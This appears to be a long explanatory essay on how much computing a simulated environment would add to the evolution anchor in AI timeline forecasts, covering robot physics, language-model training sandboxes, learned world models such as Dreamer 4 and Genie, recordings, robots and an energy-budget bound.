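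A network performs about two operations per parameter each time it chooses an action. Learning from that action takes about six more per parameter on each pass over the batch of experience, and a common training method makes several passes. With five passes, acting and learning together take about 32 operations per parameter for each action. The table compares a network of 200,000 parameters, a typical size for a walking robot's controller, with one of 7 billion, the size of a small language model. Both choose an action 50 times per simulated second.

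| Network size | Acting (FLOP per simulated second) | Acting and learning | Environment ratio, acting only | Environment ratio, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 parameters | 2×10^7 | 3×10^8 | 50 | 3 |
| 7 billion parameters | 7×10^11 | 10^13 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Simulating the body takes a broadly similar amount of computing to running and training a small network, much as Cotra described for games, but very little compared with the large network. Large robot models often choose a series of actions at once, which might cut their computing by a factor of ten or more, but the body would still take only around 1% as much as the large network.

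The acting-only column is usually the relevant one for artificial evolution, because natural selection doesn't update a brain's connections from outside, and any learning an animal does is part of running its brain. If simulating each body takes 10^9 FLOP per simulated second, the network controlling it needs about 10 million parameters to take as much computing.

The G1 is a rigid robot on flat ground, and in these timings it had no cameras. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a more realistic human body, with muscles and joints that move together as they do in a real shoulder. Simulating this body requires a physics step every 2 milliseconds, compared with every 5 for the G1, and each step takes more computation.

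Simulating vision also takes time. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a humanoid in a simulated household ran at 360 to 550 control steps per second without cameras and 210 to 278 with three cameras of only 84 by 84 pixels. Drawing the images therefore took nearly as long as the rest of the step. These figures measure elapsed time, and drawing and physics run on different hardware, so the ratio in operations may be quite different. Processing images usually increases the network's own computing too.

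### When the environment is a computer

Much of the reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 involves no simulated physics. A language model learns to fix software, use websites or operate a computer. Its environment is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run commands without damaging anything outside it. In a typical software task, the model receives a bug report, reads the files and edits them. The training program then runs tests and rewards the model if they pass.

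In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed each part of training a model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. One round of training took 366 seconds on average. Generating the model's text took 54% of that time, updating the model took 23%, and starting the sandboxes took 15%. Other overheads took the remaining 8%, so the environment's share was between 15% and 23%, depending on how much of those overheads it accounted for.

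Gao and colleagues found that some sandboxes failed to start properly in about one in ten rounds. In those rounds, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took 78% of the time spent collecting experience. The delays came mainly from downloading each sandbox's files over a crowded network and from overloaded machines. Much of the time was spent waiting, which takes almost no computation. Storing copies of the files nearby later raised the success rate above 99.99%.

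*AutoForge* (2025) gives a similar share for artificial environments in which a model uses software tools to help a simulated customer. The language model took 6.04 times as long as the environment, so the environment's share of the time was about 14%. Nearly all of that was spent waiting for a second language model, which played the customer, and running the tools took almost no time. A rival animal in a simulated world would be a bit like this customer, because most of the computing it needs would go to simulating its brain.

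Some published shares of training time cover much more than the environment. In *PEARL* (2026), "rollout", the collection of experience, took 81.8% of the elapsed time for an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. Rollout includes the time the model spends writing, so this figure is a poor measure of the sandboxes' share. Elapsed time can also understate the resources the environment uses. *Sandman* (2026) describes training in which the model keeps learning from finished tasks while other tasks wait for their sandboxes. This hides the delay, but each waiting task still takes up a place that another could use.

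The environment can be a substantial expense. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sandboxes made up more than 60% of a production system's costs over three months, excluding graphics chips. It doesn't give the sandboxes' share of the total cost, but if graphics chips made up 90%, for example, sandboxes would make up a little over 6%.

Most of that expense comes from memory. A running sandbox has to keep its files and programs ready even when idle, and operators usually reserve the most memory it might need. Actual use averaged only about 8% of a machine's memory. When Zhang and colleagues limited their VenusRL system to 256 sandboxes, training ran at about half its normal speed because there weren't enough environments to keep the graphics chips busy. So environments can slow training even if they perform hardly any operations.

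The Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs sandboxes on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single unit with about 160 machines, 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. At its busiest, it holds around 380,000 sandboxes, or about 13 per core. A core can handle that many because each sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next command. Phones, graphical programs and some operating systems need complete virtual machines, which use more resources, but lighter kinds of sandbox account for most of the total.

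Even if every core were busy, the operations would be few by the standards of AI training. At a generous 10^11 FLOP/s per core:

30,000 cores × 10^11 FLOP/s = 3×10^15 FLOP/s

That is about the combined peak speed of three Nvidia H800 chips. Gao and colleagues used 32 of them to train a fairly small model. The comparison is rough because compiling code and searching files involve little floating-point arithmetic, and chips reach their highest speeds only with low-precision numbers.

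Zhang and colleagues tested VenusRL on machines that each had 180 processor cores and eight graphics chips of the H800's generation. By the same figures, the cores' combined peak speed was at most 0.2% of the chips'. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used even less computing for its sandboxes, running 280 at a time, each with one virtual processor, for about 46 hours. If every virtual processor had run at 10^11 FLOP/s throughout, one H800 could have performed the same number of operations in under an hour and a half.

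The table shows how much the answer depends on the measure.

| Training system | What the figure measures | Environment's share |
|---|---|---|
| RollArt, successful rounds | Elapsed time | 15% to 23% |
| AutoForge | Elapsed time | 14% |
| VenusRL, production system | Money, excluding graphics chips | More than 60% |
| VenusRL, test machines | Peak operations | At most 0.2% |

Cotra's forecast is measured in operations, so the last row is the closest to what she assumed. For language models, leaving out the environment barely changes her totals. However, these environments take so little computing partly because people had already written the software, tests and websites. An evolving population would have no such ready-made problems unless a programmer supplied them.

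### Could the ratio rise?

A commenter on Sempere's post warned that the computation needed for simulation may fall more slowly than the computation needed for learning. If so, the environment ratio could rise. Cotra's estimates of algorithmic progress draw on work such as a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that training a network to a fixed accuracy on one image test took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012.

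How much this raises the environment ratio depends on the kind of progress. If an algorithm can learn from a tenth as many steps, neural and simulator compute both fall tenfold, and the ratio stays the same. If a network a tenth the size can do the same job, only neural compute falls, and the ratio rises tenfold. A hundredfold saving in neural compute, with a factor of ten from each kind of progress, would therefore raise the ratio tenfold.

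Simulators have improved too, but much of their gain has been in speed. Moving physics to a graphics chip made the G1 simulation almost 50 times as fast as eight processes on an ordinary processor, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations and can increase it. At every step, MJX, an earlier version of MuJoCo for graphics chips, checks all 502 pairs of G1 parts that might collide. MuJoCo Warp first rules out pairs that are far apart, which is the main reason it ran up to 50 times faster than MJX on the same card. Ordinary MuJoCo hardly slowed down when all the robot's parts could collide with each other, so it probably already avoided most of these unnecessary checks. Progress in rigid-body physics, measured in operations per simulated second, may therefore have been much slower than the gains in speed, which supports the commenter's argument.

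Sandboxes have become cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues fitted 905 onto a machine that previously held 100 by reserving memory according to actual use and letting similar sandboxes share it. This saves memory and money rather than computing operations, which were already few.

For most AI training, the growth of networks has mattered more than any of this. Going from 200,000 parameters to 7 billion lowers the G1's environment ratio by a factor of 35,000, and many current models are far larger. Simulators would have to become much more detailed to offset this. They might, since a more capable model may need harder problems to learn from, but for language models, harder problems have so far meant longer software tasks rather than more detailed physics simulation.

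Larger networks don't lower the ratio for the evolution anchor, though, because most of the brains it counts are still those of worms.

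## Can learned simulators, recorded data or robots replace a simulated world?

The estimates so far assume that a programmer writes the rules of the simulated world and a computer calculates every step of its physics. Some of that work might be avoided by training a neural network to imitate a world, giving the simulated animals recordings of the real one, or using their simulated brains to control robots. People already do all three, though not to rerun evolution.

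### How a learned simulator works

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that predicts how a world will respond to actions. Google's *Project Genie*, which opened to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026, lets users explore worlds that such a network generates as they move.

Dreamer 4 shows how the method works. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how they trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It has a loop of three steps:

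1. One network compresses each image into 256 short lists of numbers, called tokens.
2. An agent looks at the tokens and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse.
3. A second network takes the recent tokens and actions and predicts the tokens of the next image.

The agent then acts on the predicted image, and the loop repeats without running the game. Other parts of the second network predict rewards, so the agent can learn which actions lead to them.

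To learn to predict, the second network practises repairing images that the training program has spoiled with random noise:

noisy tokens = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clean tokens

Here τ ranges from 0, where the tokens are pure noise, to 1, where they are clean. To predict the next image, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over several passes, guided by what came before. An early version used 64 passes per image and generated only 0.8 images per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Cutting the passes to four raised the speed to 9.1 images per second but made the images much worse. Hafner and colleagues recovered most of the quality by training the network to make one large step match the result of two smaller ones. After further changes, the final version ran at 21 images per second, just above the game's 20.

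Each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so small errors can grow. Hafner and colleagues found that errors built up less when the network predicted the clean tokens than when it predicted the direction in which to change the noisy ones. They also added a little noise to the past images, which made the network less sensitive to flaws in its earlier predictions.

### Learning Minecraft without playing it

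Dreamer 4's agent first learned to copy the recorded players and then practised inside the model's predictions of the game. It first played the actual game when Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. On average, experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

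The diamonds were rare, but practice in the learned world clearly improved on copying alone, especially for the harder items. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that has since been updated, describes the world model as accurate enough to train an agent entirely on its predictions, though slower to run than earlier versions of Dreamer.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the simulator by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. In the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model, the player completed only five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built.

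Even so, Hafner and colleagues call their simulator "far from a full clone of the game". Objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, and the simulator's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. The simulator was still good enough for training because the agent learned to estimate rewards that would come after a practice run ended, and because each run started from a recorded moment, so the recordings supplied the parts of the game that the simulator could not have sustained.

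A population of evolving animals couldn't use the recordings in that way. In Bejjani and colleagues' beach world, food lay inland for about 150,000 steps before agents began to eat it. Dreamer 4's memory holds 192 images, so the food's location would have been lost from it long before then. The model might equally have generated food where there had been none.

A programmer could keep a conventional record of where everything is and use the network only to predict what happens near each animal in the next moment. This seems sensible, but someone would have to write the rules for updating the record, including what happens to food, water and carcasses while no animal is there.

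### Worlds that last a few minutes

Dreamer 4 learned one game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model runs in real time at 24 images per second and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Its memory of a place's appearance can last about a minute, so trees beside a building are still there when the user looks back.

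The company announced a successor, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026. According to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That comparison probably refers to memory, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already claimed that Genie 3 stays generally consistent for several minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* states that sessions last a few minutes and that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions.

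Two other limits matter more for evolution. Agents in Genie 3 could directly perform only a narrow range of actions, which Hafner and colleagues describe as camera movements and one general button for interacting with things. An animal limited to these actions would have little room to discover a new use for its body. Neither Genie 3 nor Genie 4 can accurately simulate several independent agents interacting in a shared world. Opponents were among the features that helped most in Avida and hide-and-seek, so learned simulators of this kind do poorly at something an evolving population would especially need.

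DeepMind has tried one of its agents, SIMA 2, in these worlds. The agent plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) built it on Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. In the games it trained on, it completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and came close to human players.

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in environments it has never seen. One Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt, which gives the agent new experience to learn from. The SIMA Team says SIMA 2 improved this way in worlds generated by Genie 3. But the team assessed the agent's behaviour in those worlds only qualitatively, and ran its numerical tests of unfamiliar environments in two ordinary games, ASKA and Minecraft. It's hard to tell from this how much an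 agent can learn in a generated world, especially since SIMA 2 had already learned a great deal before entering one.

Scoring agents in a generated video is also a problem. In a research simulator, a program can look up whether the agent lifted a cube. A generated video has no stored data about the cube, so another network has to classify the video as a success or failure. In evolution, that network would become part of the fitness function, adding computation and introducing errors.

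### A video model can cost more than the game

Dreamer 4's simulator takes far more computing than the game it imitates. The network that predicts the next image has 1.6 billion parameters. Assuming the usual two operations per parameter for each token:

1.6×10^9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 256 tokens × 4 passes × 20 images per second ≈ 7×10^13 FLOP/s

This rough count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other and turning them back into a picture. The true figure can't be much above 10^15 FLOP/s, the approximate peak speed of the H100 that runs the imitation in real time. Sempere's upper bound for Minecraft was 5×10^11 FLOP/s, so the imitation takes at least 130 times as much computing as the original.

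Hafner and colleagues wanted a method for cases such as robotics, where nobody has a good simulator and practice in the real world is slow or unsafe. They used Minecraft because it is a demanding test of the method, not to save the computation of running the game.

They also say that models such as Genie 3 often need many graphics chips to simulate one scene in real time. As an illustration, the table assumes ten chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. It compares the computing needed for one agent's world with that needed for each of three brains used earlier.

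| World for one agent | FLOP/s | Ratio to nematode brain (10^4) | Ratio to fruit fly brain (10^8) | Ratio to human brain (10^15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 5×10^11 | 5×10^7 | 5,000 | 0.0005 |
| Dreamer 4's simulator | 7×10^13 | 7×10^9 | 700,000 | 0.07 |
| Video model on ten chips, at peak | 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^8 | 10 |

For an agent with a human-sized brain, a simulator like Dreamer 4's would add about 7% to the computing needed for the brain, and a large video model could need more computing than the brain itself. Giving each of Cotra's worms its own copy of Dreamer 4's simulator would take a total of 7×10^50 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, which is close to the amount Yagudin called a disaster.

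A video model also generates only what one agent sees, so a second agent in the same meadow needs a second video, and the two videos have to be consistent. In the formula for total computation, this moves computation from the part for the shared world to the part that grows with the population.

The computation needed to train the simulator hardly matters, because the programmer trains it only once. Hafner and colleagues used up to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Even running all 1,024 at peak speed for a full year would take about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, a tiny fraction of Cotra's 10^41.

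Dreamer 4 also makes neural compute hard to separate from environment compute, because its agent is a small addition to the network that predicts the world, and both use the same internal description of what is happening. An animal's brain may work a little like this if it predicts its surroundings to choose what to do. But the brain's predictions can't replace the world, because evolution needs something outside the animal to show when they are wrong.

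### Where a learned simulator might save computing

*C. elegans* has no eyes, so a learned simulator for it could predict only touch, smell and the position of the body, which take far fewer numbers to describe than an image. Such a simulator could save the most computation where conventional physics needs very short time steps. OpenWorm's Sibernetic takes 50,000 steps and an estimated 1.5×10^13 FLOP to simulate one second of a worm's body. A network that predicted the worm's position a hundredth of a second ahead would replace 500 of those steps with one prediction.

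Suppose such a network had 500,000 parameters, which is a guess:

500,000 parameters × 2 FLOP × 100 steps per second = 10^8 FLOP/s

That is 150,000 times less computing than Sibernetic uses. It is still 10,000 times what Cotra allows for the worm's brain, and only five times less than the estimate for BAAIWorm, which uses hand-simplified physics. A network running ten times a second could have only 500 parameters if simulating the body were to take no more computing than the brain's 10^4 FLOP/s. A network that small seems unlikely to predict much about a worm in soil.

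Sibernetic itself could supply enough examples to train the network. A rerun with 10^21 worms over 10^16 seconds contains 10^37 seconds of worm life. If the programmer simulated one second in every 1.5 billion with the full physics and used it to keep training the network, that would take no more computation than the worms' brains and would still provide about 7×10^27 seconds of examples.

The same method could catch the learned simulator's mistakes. If the learned simulator takes 10^8 FLOP/s per worm, re-simulating one worm in 150,000 with Sibernetic would only double the computation. When a whole population has come to depend on an error, a random check will probably reveal it. The programmer could then retrain the network, though the population might already have spent many generations adapting to the error.

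Weather is a simpler case because it doesn't evolve. With cells of about 2 metres, a physics model needs a step every 3 milliseconds, or 1.2 million steps for each simulated hour. A neural network could in principle predict the weather an hour ahead in one step, if it were trained on enough weather at that scale. The training data would have to come from the physics model, since nobody measures the atmosphere every 2 metres. Records of modern weather would also be a poor guide to the climate hundreds of millions of years ago, when the continents and the air were different.

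Even a perfect learned weather model would do little to reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution. With weather simulated at 2-metre scale, removing it entirely would still only halve the combined computation for weather and brains. Simulating bodies takes more computation, and there learned simulators have to handle animals that keep changing.

### Predictions that flatter the agent

Evolving creatures find errors in hand-written physics, and a learned simulator has more errors to find because all its rules are approximate. Hafner and colleagues took several precautions to keep the simulated world from being too easy for the agent.

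The researchers filled half of the agent's training data with moments when players completed one of the tasks, so that it would include plenty of successful play. They trained the simulator's predictions only on the other half, which they sampled evenly, because a simulator trained mostly on recordings of people finding diamonds would predict diamonds too often.

They also hid the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the world. Otherwise the network could learn that players looking for iron usually found some, and predict that the agent would find iron just because it was looking. With the task hidden, the agent can affect the predicted world only through its actions.

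The last precaution was to penalise the agent for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned from the human players. This keeps the agent in situations the recordings cover, where the predictions are most reliable.

Evolution couldn't work under that restriction. A population that starts with random nerve nets behaves nothing like a skilled Minecraft player, and it has to discover things that no one has recorded. The penalty would discourage the new behaviour that the programmer wants to find.

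Hafner and colleagues also tested how a learned simulator handles unfamiliar places. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape called the Overworld and two stranger regions, the Nether and the End. A simulator trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether badly. It did much better when the training also included video of the Nether and the End, even without records of the players' actions there. It could apply what it had learned about actions in the Overworld, and gained 76% to 80% of the accuracy that full records of the players' actions would have added.

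The team needed records of actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video to get most of the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a simulator from ordinary video. But it still needed video of the place being simulated. No camera has filmed the seas in which the first animals with neurons lived, and evolution would soon produce bodies and habitats that weren't in any recording.

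Real video has a further drawback as a basis for this particular experiment, because it shows a world that evolution has already filled. Genie 4 can generate a crane walking across snow because real cranes walk, and their brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Dreamer 4's recordings contain 2,541 hours of decisions by human brains. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, that is:

2,541 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 9×10^21 FLOP

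An animal that evolved in a world learned from such records could benefit from all of this. It might meet simulated predators that hunt sensibly from the first day, or find that tools already exist. That could make intelligence evolve sooner, which would help an engineer who wanted intelligent software. But it would not tell us how much computing blind evolution needs when it starts with nothing, because the simulator would already contain some of evolution's results. A simulator trained only on physics, like the one for the worm's body, mostly avoids this problem.

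### Text and video as an environment

One reply to Sempere was that training data can substitute for a complex environment, and that people get the data almost free. Sempere did not dispute this, and Cotra had made a similar point about computing. Text and video record events in a very complex world but take little computing to read.

Data of this kind could also provide the graded series of problems that Shulman and Bostrom want a programmer to supply. A population that has to predict the next letter of a text can start by learning which letters are common, then improve by learning words, grammar, facts about the world and finally how to follow an argument. Each step slightly improves the score, so the population may be able to advance by random mutation. Other training methods have produced this kind of progress, but it remains an open question whether evolution could.

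Another commenter on the same post raised the main objection, which is that an agent can test and explore an environment but not a fixed set of recordings. To make up for this, the recordings would have to include the result of everything the agent might try, which the commenter compared to a giant lookup table.

Such a table would be impossibly large. Dreamer 4's agent can press any combination of 23 keys and choose among 121 mouse movements, which gives about 10^9 possible actions for each image, though most of them have much the same effect. Even if the agent chose only once per second, from just ten distinct actions, there would be 10^60 possible sequences of actions in a minute. No set of recordings could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

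A learned simulator is one answer to this objection, because it uses recordings to guess what would have happened in cases nobody recorded. *Reinforcement Learning* draws a parallel with language models, which also learn from a large set of human records and then improve by practising on text they generate themselves. In a language model, the agent and the world model are the same network. But a learned simulator's guesses are only as good as its recordings allow, so an agent that tries something truly new can't rely on them.

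Recordings also leave out things that matter for learning to act. The SIMA Team had players describe their own recorded games afterwards, but these descriptions may not have matched what the players intended at the time. So the team also recorded pairs of people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, which guaranteed that each instruction came before the action. Recorded play also contained no reasoning or dialogue, so a Gemini model wrote some for a selection of examples.

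SIMA 2's team still went on to train it by trial and error in live games. The team argues that training on fixed data alone produces passive intelligence that is poor at acting in the world. AlphaGo's history supports this view. It first learned to imitate human experts, but it became stronger by playing against itself, and its successor skipped the imitation.

The person who had suggested using training data replied that self-play also shows that an environment can need little computing. Running copies of an agent as opponents takes much less computing than training them. That is a good answer for Go, but opponents can't supply materials that the world lacks, as in hide-and-seek.

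Recordings can replace much of the environment for an engineer who wants a capable AI and doesn't mind starting from human knowledge. In a rerun of evolution, they have the same defect as a simulator learned from real video, but to a greater degree. Human text was written by brains that, by Cotra's estimate, took evolution 10^41 FLOP to produce. Using that text skips the process whose compute the evolution anchor is supposed to measure.

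### Robots in the real world

Robots act in the real world, so no computer has to calculate how wire bends or stone splits. Rounding errors also can't launch an animal into the air, as they can in a simulation. If the evolving brains ran on computers and controlled real robots, the programmer would need computing power only for the brains.

Shulman and Bostrom dismissed the idea of using robots instead of a simulated world in a footnote. They thought that the cost and the loss of speed would be prohibitive, and that robots able to survive and reproduce in the wild would be hard to build. They wrote that repeating important steps of evolution with robots large enough to be visible, moving in real time, "might take millions of years".

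They don't show how they got this figure, but a simple calculation gives something similar. *C. elegans* can go from egg to egg in three or four days. A line of animals that reproduced at that rate would pass through about 6×10^10 generations in the 600 million years since nervous systems arose. If the programmer tested every generation for just one hour:

6×10^10 generations × 1 hour ≈ 7 million years

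With one generation per year instead, it would take about 70,000 years. Better selection could reduce the number of generations, but building more robots wouldn't help directly, because each generation can't start until the results of the previous one are known.

The number of trials is also a problem for robots. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A billion robots that each completed one test an hour would need about 10^17 years to reach the lower figure. A search for intelligence doesn't have to repeat all of evolution's trials, but one that used robots would have to succeed with a tiny fraction of them.

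Simulation avoids only part of this delay. One processor core simulated the Unitree G1 at about 22 times real time, which would reduce the 7 million years to about 320,000. A graphics card could simulate thousands of copies at once, but each ran slightly slower than real time, so generations would pass no faster than with real robots. Very simple worlds could run much faster than either of these simulations, and robots have no equivalent way to speed up.

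Shulman and Bostrom's worry about robots reproducing in the wild is easier to answer, because the robots could live in a laboratory, where a program would choose the parents and a factory would build the offspring. Evolution would then require a lot of metal instead of a lot of computing. Most of the offspring would also be bad at controlling themselves. Hafner and colleagues prefer to train on recordings because it is difficult to keep a partly trained robot safe, put everything back in place after each attempt, and score the result in real time.

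A few robots could still help with a simulation. Zhang and colleagues checked physics programs against real wooden cubes, and robots could provide similar checks for pushing, gripping and falling. They could also collect examples for a learned simulator. Hafner and colleagues trained their model on recordings of a real robot, and people could then steer the robot in the model's predictions to pick up objects, flip over a bowl or move a towel. But those recordings cover one kind of robot doing the tasks it was given. Each time evolution produced a very different body, someone would have to build and record it before the simulator could predict its behavior with much confidence.

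## Is the evolution anchor still an upper bound?

Recordings and robots might reduce the computation needed to simulate an environment, but neither shows that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to evolve human-level intelligence. How much that matters depends on how the figure is used. It can be an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution, a level below which a forecast should place most of its probability, or evidence that intelligence isn't too hard to find. The figure leaves out the environment, which mainly undermines the first of these uses.

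### Three ways to use the figure

Sempere found the evolution anchor persuasive because he believed that anyone who reran evolution, or who used as much computation as evolution did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. But only rerunning evolution requires simulating an environment, and exactly 10^41 FLOP would leave no computation for that simulation.

10^41 FLOP isn't a hard upper bound, because there is no complete recipe that would work with that much computation. Adding the simplest of the worm bodies brings the total to about 1.5×10^43 FLOP, and allowing each worm the computing power of a slow graphics card brings it to 10^48. More computation wouldn't make the bound hard either, because somebody would still have to choose which brain designs to search. One rerun of evolution might also fail, since observers always find that intelligence evolved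 on their own planet, however unlikely that was. The forecaster Ege Erdil put the correction for this at between zero and six orders of magnitude.

Cotra treated the evolution anchor as only a soft upper bound. She disagreed with researchers who would say that training needs far more computation than all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, but she wrote that her hypothesis should "place substantial weight on this possibility". She centred its distribution on 10^41 FLOP, so about half of its probability lies above that. The anchor is a soft bound only because her other anchors are lower, which leaves most of the total probability below 10^41 FLOP.

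Karnofsky used her work in a similar way. He explained in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* why he finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard. In a later reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, he defended the comparison with evolution by arguing that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. This argument depends on the skill of engineers and doesn't require anyone to rerun evolution.

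The commenter who had budgeted a graphics card for each patch of ground also treated the anchor as a loose upper bound. The commenter said that adding six orders of magnitude would barely affect that use, but would matter to anyone who put a lot of probability on the anchor itself and extrapolated hardware trends towards it for decades. The commenter hadn't realised that some people did this, and thought they should stop.

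An upper bound can affect a forecast even if nobody can run a computation that large. A participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's reply gave the example of a world where every country bans training runs more than ten times larger than today's biggest, and then someone proves that a run a hundred times larger would produce human-level AI. The ban still forbids that run. But if a hundred times is enough, ten times might be enough after a few years of research, so human-level AI is more likely than it seemed before the proof, even under the ban. The same participant thought that at least 90% of the probability should lie below 10^43 FLOP, the figure used in that debate. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that a huge company with that much computing, billions of dollars and several years would still fail without the kind of idea that appears only once every one to three decades.

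The anchor can also be evidence of how hard the search is. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that are easily confused. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's work. The argument from problem difficulty is that blind variation and selection found human intelligence, so workable designs can't be extremely rare or well hidden, and engineers will probably find one by some method of their own, without repeating evolution.

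The cost of simulating an environment is a direct objection to the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It barely affects the argument from problem difficulty, because evolution succeeded regardless of how much computing a simulation of its environment would take. A weakness of that argument is its assumption that something manageable for evolution won't be extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say this optimism needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and add that anyone optimistic enough about programmers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all. The argument from problem difficulty also gives no figure in FLOP, so nobody can use it to estimate when to expect a result.

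### The Earth's energy budget

Erdil proposed bounding evolution's computation by the energy available to life, which avoids counting neurons. Computing takes energy, nearly all of life's energy comes from the Sun, and scientists know how much solar energy the Earth receives.

The link between energy and computing is Landauer's limit. When a computer erases a bit, it resets a memory that could have held either 0 or 1 to a fixed value, and the record of which it held is lost. Thermodynamics doesn't allow that loss for free, so the computer has to release at least a small amount of heat:

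minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 3×10^-21 joules. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the inputs can't be recovered from the answer. For example, a sum of 7 might have come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run backwards, could in principle avoid the limit.

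As Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation, Erdil begins with 4×10^24 joules a year for the whole Earth and a temperature of 3 K, close to that of outer space:

4×10^24 J ÷ 3×10^-23 J per bit ≈ 10^47 bit erasures a year

He then makes four rough deductions.

| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
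| Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

Together these total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, or 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

We can check part of this against the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain uses 2×10^-14 joules per FLOP, roughly 7 million times the room-temperature minimum for erasing one bit. Erdil's allowances for erasures per FLOP and for wasted energy multiply to between 10^6 and 10^8, a range that includes the brain's ratio.

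Ahuja and Schmidt liked this method because the supply of sunlight is known to within orders of magnitude, whereas the number of worms and the computation in each are guesses. They thought it would cover everything that neurons did by a wide margin, but were less sure what else it covered. A cell copying its DNA plausibly processes information, but it is less clear whether a rotting log or a species going extinct does.

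### A lower figure that doesn't add up

They then tried to tighten the bound, since most sunlight never powers anything like computation and some of it reflects back into space. They assumed that a person turns energy into computation at least as efficiently as the Earth does on average, and used human efficiency in place of Landauer's limit. One version divides the energy in a person's food by the computation in the brain, and the other counts only the energy the brain uses. They report upper bounds of about 2×10^40 FLOP for food and 6×10^40 for the brain, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2×10^37 and 9×10^37.

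These totals look far too low. A person eats enough to supply about 100 watts, which is 10^-13 joules per FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. A direct calculation then gives:

- Energy over a billion years: 4×10^24 J × 10^9 = 4×10^33 J
- At the whole body's efficiency: 4×10^33 ÷ 10^-13 = 4×10^46 FLOP
- At the brain's efficiency: 4×10^33 ÷ (2×10^-14) = 2×10^47 FLOP

Both results are more than a million times the published bounds. One guess is that Ahuja and Schmidt also applied Erdil's deductions for unused sunlight and wasted energy, which together lower the estimate by at least six orders of magnitude. If so, they counted the wasted energy twice, because a real brain's energy use already includes it.

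The estimate's size is a simpler reason to doubt that it is an upper bound. Spread over a billion years, 6×10^40 FLOP is about 2×10^24 FLOP/s, or about as much as two billion human brains perform. More than two billion people are alive today, and they live on a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An upper bound on the computation that all that sunlight could support should be much higher.

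If the only deduction kept is the one for sunlight that evolution didn't use, a factor of 100 to 1,000, the estimate is between 4×10^43 and 2×10^45 FLOP, close to Erdil's own answer. The energy budget therefore doesn't support a figure below Cotra's, although Ahuja and Schmidt had hoped it would. Within that budget, brains and other living things could have done up to about 10,000 times as much computing as Cotra counted.

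### Why the energy budget doesn't cover the world

Even with a sound energy budget, a programmer couldn't work out how much computing a rerun of evolution would need. The budget limits how much computing the Earth could have done, but a rerun also has to simulate many things that the Earth did without computing. Ahuja and Schmidt concede that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a computer with the Earth's entire energy supply might still be unable to simulate the Earth.

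The worm shows how large the difference can be. OpenWorm's nematode weighs about 3.5 micrograms. At a person's rate of energy use per kilogram, it would live on about 5 billionths of a watt. Simulating its body in Sibernetic takes an estimated 1.5×10^13 FLOP/s, and a computer as efficient as the human brain would need 0.3 watts to do that, or 60 million times as much. (Small animals use more energy per gram than large ones, but the difference is nowhere near that big.)

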